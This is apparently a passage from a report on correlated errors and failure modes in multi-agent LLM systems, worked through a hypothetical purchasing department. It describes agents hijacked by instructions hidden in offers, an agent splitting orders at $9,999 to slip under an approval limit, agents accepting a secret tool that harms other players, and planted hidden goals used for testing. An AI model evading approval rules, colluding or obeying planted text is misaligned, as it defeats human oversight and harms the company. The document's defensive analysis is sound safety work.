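The two highest correlations in the table come from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four small models questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Agents answered separately, so they could not influence one another. The errors of two agents on the same model had an average correlation of 0.679, so ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. For agents on different models, the average was 0.396, so ten are equivalent to about 2.2.

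Begin and colleagues also had copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers in a simulated prediction market, where the price of an answer rises as agents buy it. A single agent was right 70.2 percent of the time. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right between 66.0 and 69.6 percent of the time, so adding agents brought no measurable benefit.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. For each question, they separated the model's average error from the random variation between its answers. The random variation was practically uncorrelated between copies of a model, so the copies behaved as independent draws. But all copies of a model share its average error, which made up about 91 percent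 of the variation in errors across questions.

Averaging the answers of thirty copies removes most of the random error but none of the error they share. It reduced the typical error by only 1.7 percent. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent if the copies had been equally likely to guess too high or too low on each question. By the formula, the thirty copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent members.

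Debate did not help either. Three rounds reduced the spread of the agents' estimates by 93 percent but hardly changed their shared error. A manager who saw thirty nearly identical estimates would have had more reason to trust them, even though they were barely more accurate than before the debate.

### Different models with similar mistakes

The drop from 0.679 to 0.396 suggests that using different models helps, but different models still make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models in total, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

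Some of that agreement is due to chance. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models picking among them at random would agree one time in three. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and ten options for most questions, the models agreed 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent expected by chance.

This baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. If mistaken models choose one wrong answer 70 percent of the time and the other two 15 percent each, two mistaken models will agree 53.5 percent of the time, even if they have nothing else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore used a stricter baseline for 38 models. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to the same question coincide. The pairs still failed together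 more than expected, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

The stricter baseline is better for testing whether two particular models are unusually alike. But a wrong answer that every model tends to give is still a shared failure for the purchasing department, and a correction that leaves it out of the count makes the department look safer than it is.

Several studies have used such correlations to estimate how many independent models a group is effectively equivalent to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three companies' models. Hossain and colleagues had models choose the better of two responses.

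| Source | Group | Average r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models from 3 companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | 5 models | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, each with 2 different prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |

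People's errors correlate too, because some events surprise everyone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the usual correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, so ten people would be equivalent to about 2.7 to 5.3 independent forecasters.

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time when they all agreed.

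### Why a different company's name is not enough

A company without test results might choose models from different providers, or from different families of related models, and hope that their errors differ. Hossain and colleagues tested whether they do in September 2026. The errors of leading models from different providers correlated at 0.42, and those of three Gemini models from one provider correlated at 0.40. Among the small models, errors of models from the same family were slightly less correlated than the rest on one set of questions and more correlated on another.

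Other studies suggest the same. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish models of the same family from the rest. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from different families, Gemma and Qwen. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a provider raised agreement on wrong answers, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they had different makers.

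By contrast, *CritICL* (2026) found that models from the same family are prone to much more similar kinds of failure than models from different families. But this compares overall failure profiles, and two models can both be bad at arithmetic without failing on the same sums. The effect is clearer when two agents run on the same model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs written by twelve models and found that programs from the same model failed together more often than programs from different models.

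Tieman and Markou suggest a way to choose models without relying on labels. They compressed two models' ordinary answers together, as a zip program does, to see how many patterns the texts shared beyond their mix of characters. Excess shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. The relationship is fairly weak, but the method needs no access to a model's inner workings. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring the correlation between models' failures directly, and measuring it again whenever a provider updates a model.

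The high correlation among the most accurate models may partly come from labelling errors. If a reference answer is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and the models seem to fail together. If 3 percent of the reference answers were wrong and three judges otherwise erred independently 5 percent of the time, their recorded errors would correlate at about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues tested how random labelling errors affected the results for their ten weaker judges and found little change. But those judges were wrong over a third of the time, so a few labelling errors would hardly matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 percent of the time on average, so labelling errors could explain a good part of their correlation of 0.56.

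### Preference training as an explanation

Begin and colleagues argue that copies of a model err together largely because of preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons of answers to produce the kind that people or other models preferred. They say this training makes the model concentrate on one favoured answer, so its copies vary less.

Their best evidence comes from Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers released versions from before and after this step. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it, using the formula for two approvers.

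| | 8 billion parameters, before → after | 70 billion parameters, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between copies | 0.56 → 0.80 | 0.47 → 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 64.4% → 66.7% | 67.9% → 78.1% |
| Two copies both wrong | 25% → 29% | 20% → 18% |

Preference training made the copies more alike, but two copies of the larger model would be wrong together slightly less often afterwards, because the model also made fewer mistakes. A correlation can rise simply because random errors disappear, and it can fall because an agent gets worse. When Begin and colleagues set the randomness of Llama's output very high, the correlation dropped to 0.21, but accuracy also fell from about 70 to 62 percent.

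The same problem affects the most dramatic comparison, in which the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.64. Before preference training, the model was right only 54.3 percent of the time on questions with two options, so it was close to guessing, and independent guesses don't correlate.

In their own test, Hossain and colleagues gave three small models further preference training and compared their errors before and after. The average correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This doesn't refute Begin and colleagues, since 12 of the 15 pairs were of different models, and all three models had already gone through instruction training. Together, the two studies suggest that preference training makes copies of a model more alike but doesn't by itself explain why models from different companies share mistakes.

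Begin and colleagues' choice of questions also limits their claim. Their test was designed to elicit popular misconceptions, which models may have picked up from the same texts before any preference training. The researchers acknowledge that this may inflate the correlations.

### One attack on many models

An attacker who finds a text that hijacks one of three copies of a model can reuse it on the other two. It may not work on both, because outputs are partly random and the copies may have different instructions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats such an attack as a shock common to all agents on the model, and proves that adding more of these agents doesn't dilute the risk from it.

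If the department uses three different models, the attack has to transfer from one to another. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, some strategies worked against several companies' models. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) mapped the weak spots of five models on a grid of behaviours. All five failed in 28 cells, and in another 64 only one did. The two models with the greatest overlap, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, came from different companies. On a scale where 1 means identical weak spots, they scored 0.69, while the three Claude models in the study scored 0.48 to 0.55 with one another. A provider's name therefore seems a poor guide to shared weaknesses as well as shared mistakes. However, two models can be weak in the same area without being vulnerable to exactly the same text.

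*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) scores a group of models by counting how many different attacks it takes to compromise a given share of them, then dividing by the group's size. Suppose an attacker wants to break 17 out of 20 models. If one attack works on all 17, the score is 1/20, or 0.05. If each model needs its own attack, the score is 17/20, or 0.85. The usual measure, the success rate against each model separately, could be the same in both cases.

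The researchers showed this with 20 programs that recognise handwritten digits. They trained all 20 further on labels from one teacher model. Afterwards, an attacker needed considerably fewer attacks to break 85 percent of the group. Testing each program separately would have missed this change, because the programs were not noticeably easier to attack individually.

Language models are often trained on another model's output, a practice known as distillation. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report lower scores for groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus 4.6 than for the corresponding groups of parent models. Three models with different names may therefore share weaknesses learned from one teacher. The method assumes an attacker who can inspect the models, which a dishonest chair supplier usually can't do with commercial ones. Like the grid of weak spots, it shows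 that shared vulnerabilities exist, but not how often one attack would take over several members of a working system.

### Choosing alike without communicating

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Two copies given the same text compute the same probabilities, but each makes its own random draw, so their outputs can differ. If one option has a probability of 95 percent, though, both copies will choose it about 90 percent of the time (0.95²). This can happen without the copies exchanging messages or even being told that the other exists.

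This also happens when no option is better than another. *Forty Questions* (2026) asked 94 models to make free one-word choices, such as naming a colour or a villain, and used the answers to identify each model. This can work only if a model's answers resemble its own earlier answers more than they resemble other models' answers.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) describes a similar pattern in software. Programmers often set a starting number, called a seed, so that they can repeat a random calculation. Any number will do, but 42 became much more common as programmers began to use AI assistants. But their overall approaches to problems remained diverse. Copies of a model may therefore agree more on details that people leave to the model than on whole plans.

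The same mechanism could apply to an unintended goal. Suppose 1 percent of requests mention a missed deadline, and the checker's model skips its lookups on 90 percent of those requests and on no others. It then misbehaves on 0.9 percent of all requests. Suppose a second model also misbehaves on 0.9 percent of requests, but at random. A company that tests one copy at a time on ordinary requests will find the same rate for both models.

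When three copies check each request, at least two copies of the first model will skip their lookups in about one request in 100, compared with about one in 4,100 for the second model. If the department requires two independent confirmations, that rule will fail about forty times as often with the first model. A monitor that reads messages between the checkers would not catch these failures, because the checkers don't message each other.

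These figures are invented. The studies of colours and seeds tested harmless choices, and the trigger experiments by Dubiński and colleagues don't measure how often several copies misbehave together. The measured correlations for factual errors can't be used to estimate that rate, because a model may be consistently wrong about a fact but inconsistent in how it pursues a goal.

The department's agents also don't receive the same text. The coordinator reads managers' requests and the payer reads invoices, and their memory files diverge over months. They may still make the same choice if the trigger is in text they share, such as a common set of instructions. But making the same choice can keep agents from working together, as when three copies each try to claim the last delivery slot.

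### When one model is the better choice

A good model can fail less often alone than several weaker ones do together, so mixing models is not always better. Suppose the best available model lets through 5 percent of bad orders and two cheaper ones let through 15 percent each. If the cheaper models' errors were independent, requiring approval from both would let through only 2.25 percent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, the pair would let through 7.35 percent, more than the best model alone.

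Experiments often find that a mix of models does no better than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but wrong answers sometimes won the vote because the models that were wrong mostly chose the same one. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of models on their main set of questions, and none was significantly better than a team made up only of the best model. The twelve models that wrote programs gave a similar result.

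These comparisons favour the single model somewhat, because the researchers identified the best one after marking the answers. In Kohli's study, Qwen3-32B came first on one set of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. A department without a marked set of its own past decisions wouldn't know which model to choose, and using a mixture of models would at least protect it from picking the worst.

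A single model is also easier to test thoroughly. If a model passes 1,000 test cases without a failure, the company can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate on such cases is below about 0.3 percent. If the company divides those cases among three models, it can only be that confident that each model's rate is below about 0.9 percent. When the company finds a fault, one correction to the model or its instructions reaches every copy, whereas three models may need three different corrections. But a faulty update also reaches every copy, so the company would have to test each new version before switching all seven agents to it.

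Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea of algorithmic monoculture in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than less accurate, independent judgements would.

Suppose two hospitals in the same town each choose a supplier of blood bags. Their own buyers pick a reliable one 85 percent of the time, independently of each other, and a language model does so 90 percent of the time. Each hospital is more likely to get a reliable supplier by using the model. But if both use it and get the same recommendation, the chance that neither has a reliable supplier rises from 2.25 to 10 percent.

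## When extra and different agents make a system safer

Whether another agent makes the purchasing department safer depends on how many members must go wrong before harm follows. All three assessors see every bidder's prices, so any one of them could leak the prices to a competitor. If each has a 1 percent chance of going bad in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 percent. With only one assessor it would be 1 percent. In a company with 100 such agents, it is

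1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%

To outvote the sound members and pick the wrong supplier, two of the three assessors have to go bad:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%

Having three assessors instead of one almost triples the risk of a leak but cuts the risk of a bad vote to about a thirtieth. To make a leak less likely, the company would have to let fewer agents see the prices.

### Causes that members share

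The figure of 0.03 percent assumes that the assessors have nothing in common that could make them go bad together. Engineers who design safety equipment usually drop this assumption with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, the model splits each component's risk p into two parts. A share β comes from causes that make all the components fail at once, and the rest is independent. For two failures out of three, the risk is approximately

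βp + 3((1 − β)p)²

If a tenth of each assessor's 1 percent risk comes from a common cause, the combined risk is 0.001 + 3 × 0.009² = 0.00124, or about 0.12 percent. That is about four times the risk without a common cause, and the common cause accounts for about 80 percent of it.

| Harm follows if | Nothing shared | A tenth of each member's risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 3 goes bad | 2.97% | 2.77% |
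| Any one of 100 goes bad | 63.4% | 59.5% |
| At least 2 of 3 go bad | 0.030% | 0.124% |
| At least 3 of 5 go bad | 0.001% | 0.101% |

Going from three assessors to five would cut the risk of a bad vote about thirtyfold if there were no common cause. With a common cause, it cuts the risk by less than a fifth, and no number of assessors can bring the risk below 0.1 percent. In the rows where one bad member is enough, a common cause slightly lowers the risk because failures that would have happened at different times now happen together, but this also means that all hundred agents go bad at once.

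Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in the industrial standard IEC 61508 that gives β values of 0.5 to 5 percent for control units, and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and the equipment they trigger. β may be much higher for language-model agents. When failures are rare, β roughly equals the correlation r between two members' failures, and the correlations measured for factual errors were often 0.4 or higher. With β at 40 percent, two of the three assessors would go bad 0.41 percent of the time, so the vote would remove only a little more than half the risk of relying on one assessor. However, those correlations come from questions that models often got wrong, and they may not hold for rare failures.

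The model also assumes that a common cause always hits every member, so it overestimates the risk from a flaw that affects only two agents out of ten.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers had hoped to avoid common causes of failure by having people work separately. In N-version programming, several programmers each write the same program from one specification, all the versions run, and the system uses the majority's output. If the versions failed independently, three fairly good programs would make one extremely reliable system.

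Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and then all of them ran on the same million inputs.

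Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Having the programs written at two universities did not prevent shared faults, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

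The students made similar mistakes because parts of the problem were hard. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program failed every time the other did.

Hard inputs can make agents fail together even if they don't copy each other. Suppose that 2 percent of the offers the purchasing department receives are poor scans, and that each reader agent misreads a random half of those but never misreads a clean offer. Each reader is then wrong on 1 percent of offers. If their errors were independent across all offers, two readers would both misread 0.01 percent of them. Instead, both misread a quarter of the poor scans, which is 0.5 percent of all offers. With three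 readers, at least two misread half of the poor scans, or 1 percent of all offers, so a majority vote is wrong as often as a single reader.

In general, if θ is the chance that a reader misreads a particular offer, two readers both misread an offer with probability

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if all offers are equally hard. This calculation assumes that every reader finds the same offers hard. If one reader struggles only with poor scans and another only with tables that run over two pages, they may never fail on the same offer, whereas independent readers sometimes would. A company therefore gains more by looking for readers with different weak spots than by hoping that separate work will produce them.

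Proponents of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis, objected that the experiment had used a casual programming process and that stricter methods would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics' own studies had not tested for independence. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities tested for it and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

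The reply also contains the best evidence for diversity. An average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and an average group of three that voted failed on about 40. Given the versions' individual failure rates, the group would have failed on about one input if the versions had failed independently. In the NASA experiment, voting lowered the failure rate from 0.6 to 0.02 percent. So voting among different versions made failures 17 to 30 times rarer, a large benefit, though far smaller than independent failures would have given.

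Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) modeled how versions of a program come to fail together, and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not make the faults responsible much rarer. In their reply, Knight and Leveson add that programs could fail on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. Comparing descriptions of two agents' flaws would therefore not show whether the agents fail together.

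Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when a system must be extremely reliable. To be 95 percent confident that two approvers would both miss the same bad order less than once in a million, the purchasing department would need to test them on about three million bad orders without both missing the same one.

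Some engineers run different versions of a program only to detect errors. Knight and Leveson describe the controls for the flaps and slats on the wings of the Airbus A310, where two programs ran side by side. If their results differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. On the Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Neither system had to work out which program was right. The purchasing department could do the same by holding a payment whenever two members disagree, as long as the chairs aren't needed urgently.

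### Challengers, inspectors and mixed teams

Language models have made N-version programming cheap enough for people to try it again, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. But most designers of agent teams add a checker instead of additional complete versions.

Huang and colleagues tested two forms of checking in teams with a faulty agent. The Challenger is an added instruction for every agent to question what it receives from others. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects errors. The table shows the percentage of 164 programming problems that a team of three solved.

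| Protection | No faulty agent | Programmer with faulty instructions | Errors inserted into the programmer's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

In the best case, the two together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost, or 96.4 percent. The Challenger alone recovered most of these points without an extra agent.

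All the agents, including the Inspector, ran on the same model, which is now old. The Inspector could succeed because Huang and colleagues had inserted the faults from outside and the model could recognise them. The experiment doesn't show that a model can catch mistakes it tends to make itself. The researchers also never tested a faulty Inspector, although a faulty agent that can rewrite every message is as dangerous as a faulty orchestrator.

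Using a different model for the checker may not be enough to prevent shared blind spots. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams of mixed models on three tasks. For code, one model wrote and another reviewed, in all six writer-reviewer pairings of three models. For hiring, each evaluator ran on a different model. For peer review, the author, the reviewer and the meta-reviewer (the role in charge) each ran on a different model. The mixed teams still had shared blind spots in all three tasks. Drawing more random samples from one model did not help either, because the answers varied on the surface but the group still reached the same consensus.

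A mixed team can also do worse than a uniform one. Bertalanič and Fortuna had five copies of one small model debate with five copies of another. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team scored below a team of only the better model. The worst result came on hard maths problems, where the mixed team of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B solved 33.7 percent and the Qwen-only team solved 58.8 percent. The mixed team also fell behind when each agent only reviewed its own answers, so exchanging arguments can't be the only reason.

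A simple vote shows how weak members drag down a strong one. Suppose one assessor is right 95 percent of the time and two others 70 percent, all independently. The majority is right when the strong assessor and at least one weak one are right, or when both weak ones are right and the strong one is wrong:

0.95 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.05 × 0.7² = 88.9%

The department would do better to ask the strong assessor alone. Adding two weaker members of accuracy q to a strong one of accuracy p helps only if q/(1 − q) is greater than the square root of p/(1 − p). If the strong member is right 95 percent of the time, the weaker ones have to be right at least 81.4 percent of the time. They have to be even more accurate if the members tend to fail together.

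Adding a model from another company also gives attackers a new way into the system. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) studies debates with one compromised participant, a realistic threat when some answers come from outside tools or suppliers. It concludes that mixed groups are neither "categorically unsafe" nor "categorically beneficial".

### What each kind of difference removes

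Tieman and Markou argue that diversity has to fit the failure it is meant to prevent. They draw on ecology, where species that do different jobs make an ecosystem more capable, but the ecosystem withstands a shock better only if several species do the same job and respond to the shock differently. In the purchasing department, running the reader and the payer on different models adds no redundancy, because neither can do the other's work.

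They also recommend comparing whole agents, including their instructions, memory and tools. Two agents on different models can still fail together if both consult the same supplier file. Rausand and Lundteigen separate the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the common feature that exposes several components to that cause. If Alder hides an instruction in its offer, the instruction is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that all three assessors open the offer. Each kind of diversity removes only some coupling factors.

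| What differs | Common causes it can remove | Common causes it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | A flaw, backdoor or faulty update in one model | Hard inputs, shared training texts, forged documents | Testing several models, some of them weaker |
| Training data | Misconceptions from the same texts or teacher model | Hard inputs, forged documents | Companies can rarely inspect it |
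| Information seen | A forged document, or an instruction hidden in one offer | Flaws in a shared model | Finding a second source and waiting for it |
| Tools | A broken or hijacked search service | Flaws in a shared model | More software to maintain |
| Ordinary software in place of a model | Persuasion, hidden instructions, models' blind spots | Mistakes in the rule or the data it uses | Programming, and no help with cases the rule doesn't cover |
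| Human approval | Flaws that all the agents share | Errors in documents that the person also trusts | Time and attention |

A system can look diverse and still depend on a single input. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes 44 agents that decide how an investor should divide money between shares, bonds and other assets. Twenty-one of them build portfolios by different methods. One must propose a portfolio as unlike the average of the others as possible, while keeping at least 75 percent of the best available ratio of return to risk. Using different methods gives a stronger kind of diversity than giving three copies of one agent different job titles. But many of the methods use the same return forecasts, which all start from one agent's view of the economy. If that agent misjudges a recession, the error can reach many of the portfolios at once. Portfolios built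 by simple rules, such as dividing the money equally, would not be affected. Ang and colleagues present one run of the system and did not test it with a faulty agent.

Human approval guards against the widest range of shared flaws, but people can only review what reaches them. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, orders above $10,000 need the finance chief's approval. To get stock quickly, an agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999. The approval rule would work better if ordinary software added up all orders to the same supplier and compared the total with the limit.

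### Why a checker should differ from what it checks

A checker's value depends on how many of the other agent's mistakes it catches, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. Suppose the agent that reads the offers gets the price wrong on 10 in 1,000. A second agent on the same model also misreads 10, and on 7 of those it gives the same wrong price as the first, so comparing the two leaves 7 errors undetected. A cruder check, such as a program that compares the unit price times the quantity with the total on the offer, might wrongly flag 50 offers but miss only one of the first agent's errors. It is less accurate overall than the second agent but catches more of the first agent's mistakes, though a person has to look at the 50 offers it wrongly flagged.

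An agent too weak to be given a vote can still be useful as a checker if it can stop orders but not approve them. Its mistakes then delay purchases instead of causing bad ones.

The checker should also see different text from the maker, because an agent that reads the maker's explanation along with the work can be misled by it. Huang and colleagues found that a faulty piece of code got past all six of their systems when it had a comment saying the bug had been corrected. Without the comment, the error was detected. Ordinary software can't be misled in this way. One of the teams used a compiler, a program that translates code and rejects it if the grammar is wrong, and inserting grammatical errors had hardly any effect on that team. But a compiler accepts grammatical code that does the wrong thing, so it could not replace the tester.

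### The purchasing department on the same budget

Suppose the company can afford seven shares of computing power, one for each of the present agents. It could spend them differently:

| Task | Present department | Shares | Redesigned department | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating | One agent | 1 | One agent | 1 |
| Reading offers | One reader | 1 | Two readers on different models, one using the text and one an image of the page | 2 |
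| Checking suppliers | One checker | 1 | One checker that uses the company register and the bank, and never opens the offer | 1 |
| Choosing | Three assessors on one model | 3 | One assessor on the best model available, at twice the price | 2 |
| Paying | One agent | 1 | An ordinary program | Almost 0 |
| Testing | Nothing | 0 | Old offers with known answers, after every model update | 1 |

At present, the coordinator, the reader or the payer could each send money to the wrong account alone. If each has a 1 percent risk of doing so, the combined risk is 2.97 percent, and the three assessors don't lower it. In the new design, the program pays only if the checker confirms from its own sources that the account number from the offer belongs to the supplier. Two readers would not be enough, because both would correctly copy a fraudster's number from a forged invoice. If the reading and the checking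 each fail 1 percent of the time, and a tenth of that risk comes from causes that make both fail together, the program pays a wrong account 0.11 percent of the time (0.001 + 0.009²). A mistake in the program itself would add to this risk and could affect every payment, so the company should keep the program short and test it thoroughly.

The second reader is there to catch misread prices. If each reader misreads 1 percent of offers, and both make the same mistake in a tenth of those cases, they disagree on about 1.8 percent of offers. With fifty offers a week, a manager would have to open about one original document a week to settle a disagreement. The manager would also approve any order that takes a supplier's total above a fixed limit.

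The department stops having three copies of one model vote on suppliers. It loses little protection against honest mistakes, because the three copies were worth little more than one independent member. But a single hijacked assessor could now choose the supplier. To make hijacking harder, the company can send the assessor only prices, dates and other fixed fields, but then the assessor can't notice a clause in the small print, such as a charge for unloading the chairs.

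The new department also stops more often. If each agent is out of action 2 percent of the time, independently of the others, the present department, which needs four particular agents and any two of the three assessors, is stopped 7.9 percent of the time. The new one needs all five of its agents and is stopped 9.6 percent of the time. An office can probably tolerate that, but a hospital that buys blood bags might prefer to spend the seventh share on a standby coordinator. That would reduce the figure to 7.8 percent but leave nothing for testing.

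## How to test a multi-agent system with a bad member in it

The redesigned purchasing department uses some of its computing power on old offers with known answers, but those runs include no bad members. To learn how the department performs with a bad member, the company has to add one to a copy of the system that can't send real money.

For the original department, with its payer agent and three assessors, the company writes down the property it wants to protect before any runs. The property must be in a form that software can check, such as "money goes only to an account that the checker has confirmed". The company also measures how many legitimate orders go through, because a department could satisfy that property by refusing every order.

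The company then makes one member bad, runs a set of requests, restores that member and moves on to the next position. It needs to test only one of the three assessors, unless they speak in a fixed order, in which case it should test the last speaker separately. It should test the coordinator as well. Because a shared flaw can affect several members at once, the company should also run a test in which all the agents on the same model are bad at the same time.

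Each position needs a separate test for each threat model:

- For accidental faults, software alters some of the figures the member passes on, at the error rate the company has measured.
- For hijacking, testers plant instructions in an offer to see how often they gain control of the member. In separate runs they control the member directly, to see how much damage it can do.
- For intrinsic misalignment, testers give the member a hidden goal, such as closing cases quickly whatever the result.

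Doing the two hijacking tests separately takes far fewer runs than combining them. If planted text hijacks the payer 2 percent of the time, and a hijacked payer sends money to the wrong account half of the time, a combined test would show harm in only 1 percent of runs. The hidden goal is a less faithful imitation, because an agent instructed to skip lookups may do so more clumsily than one that learned the habit in training.

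The company also runs the same requests through the intact system, since sound agents make mistakes too. Once the copy passes, the company can give the real department a small budget and raise it in steps. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of testing in their 2025 report, with each stage exposing the organisation to slightly more harm.

### Removing the interaction

The remaining comparison is with a system in which the agents don't interact. The simplest version is a single agent that runs on the same model, has all seven members' tools and receives the same offers. Suppose that after testers hide an instruction in the offers, the department pays the wrong account 12 percent of the time. What the company should do about it depends on how the single agent does:

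| Wrong payments by a single agent | Wrong payments by the department | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | The department inherits the agent's weakness |
| 4% | 12% | Interaction amplifies the weakness |
| 0% | 12% | The combination of agents creates the failure |
| 30% | 12% | Dividing the work protects the department |

If the department inherits the weakness from its individual agents, the company needs a better model or a filter on incoming offers, and rearranging the agents would waste money. If interaction between the agents amplifies the weakness, restricting communication between two of them may be enough.

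Yang and colleagues distinguish these first three explanations and add a fourth kind of failure, which exists only in groups.

An inherited failure happens about as often when the agents don't interact. For example, an agent that misreads poor scans would misread them just as often if it did the whole job alone.

An amplified failure is one that can happen to a single agent but becomes more likely, more lasting or more harmful when agents interact. For example, a hijacked reader working alone could only write a false account number into a file, but in the department, the payer sends money to that account.

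Some failures appear only when several agents or steps are combined. Yang and colleagues cite a study of conjunctive prompt attacks, in which an attacker splits a harmful instruction into fragments that look harmless. The study tested each fragment alone and then all of them together, a comparison needed to show that the combination causes the harm. Another study they cite found that a group can reach a false conclusion from reports that are each true.

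Some failures, such as collusion, exist only in groups. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, tested 12 models in two games, one about bluffing and one about managing a shared resource. They offered agents a secret tool that would help them and harm the other players. Agents accepted the tool when it gave them an advantage, even though its description called it unfair and harmful to others. To study such a failure, testers have to keep the group and change the relationship between the agents, for instance by removing the secret tool.

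The comparison is fair only if both systems have the same model, tools and documents, and if the same event counts as a failure in both. Testers can also keep all seven agents and replace one member's messages with messages recorded in a clean run. If the wrong payments stop, the failure depended on that member's messages.

### What published evaluations leave out

Most published evaluations don't compare the team with a single agent. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works, and this comparison would have made sense in 21 of them, but only 6 made it. The other 15 show that an attack works on a team, but not whether it would have worked just as well on one agent. Another comparison keeps the team and changes a relationship within it. This was appropriate in 36 works, and 12 did it. Some works are in both counts because they study several kinds of failure.

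Results from different evaluations are also hard to compare. Thirteen of the works calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different events. If each of seven agents independently obeys a planted instruction 10 percent of the time, the success rate is 10 percent per agent, but 52 percent per run when one obedient agent is enough (1 − 0.9⁷). Yang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the unit and the event they count. Only 18 of the 44 works gave the exact number of agents.

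### What TAMAS tests

TAMAS, a set of tests that Kavathekar and colleagues published in November 2025, covers more kinds of bad member than most. It contains 300 attacks, ten for each of six types in each of five fields (news, education, finance, healthcare and law). Every team has four agents with different jobs. TAMAS also includes 100 harmless tasks to measure whether the teams can do ordinary work.

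The researchers tested ten models in AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents, and some of them in a second framework, CrewAI. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded in AutoGen, where the agents worked under an orchestrator, took turns in a fixed order, or chose who went next.

| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed order | Agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction in the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
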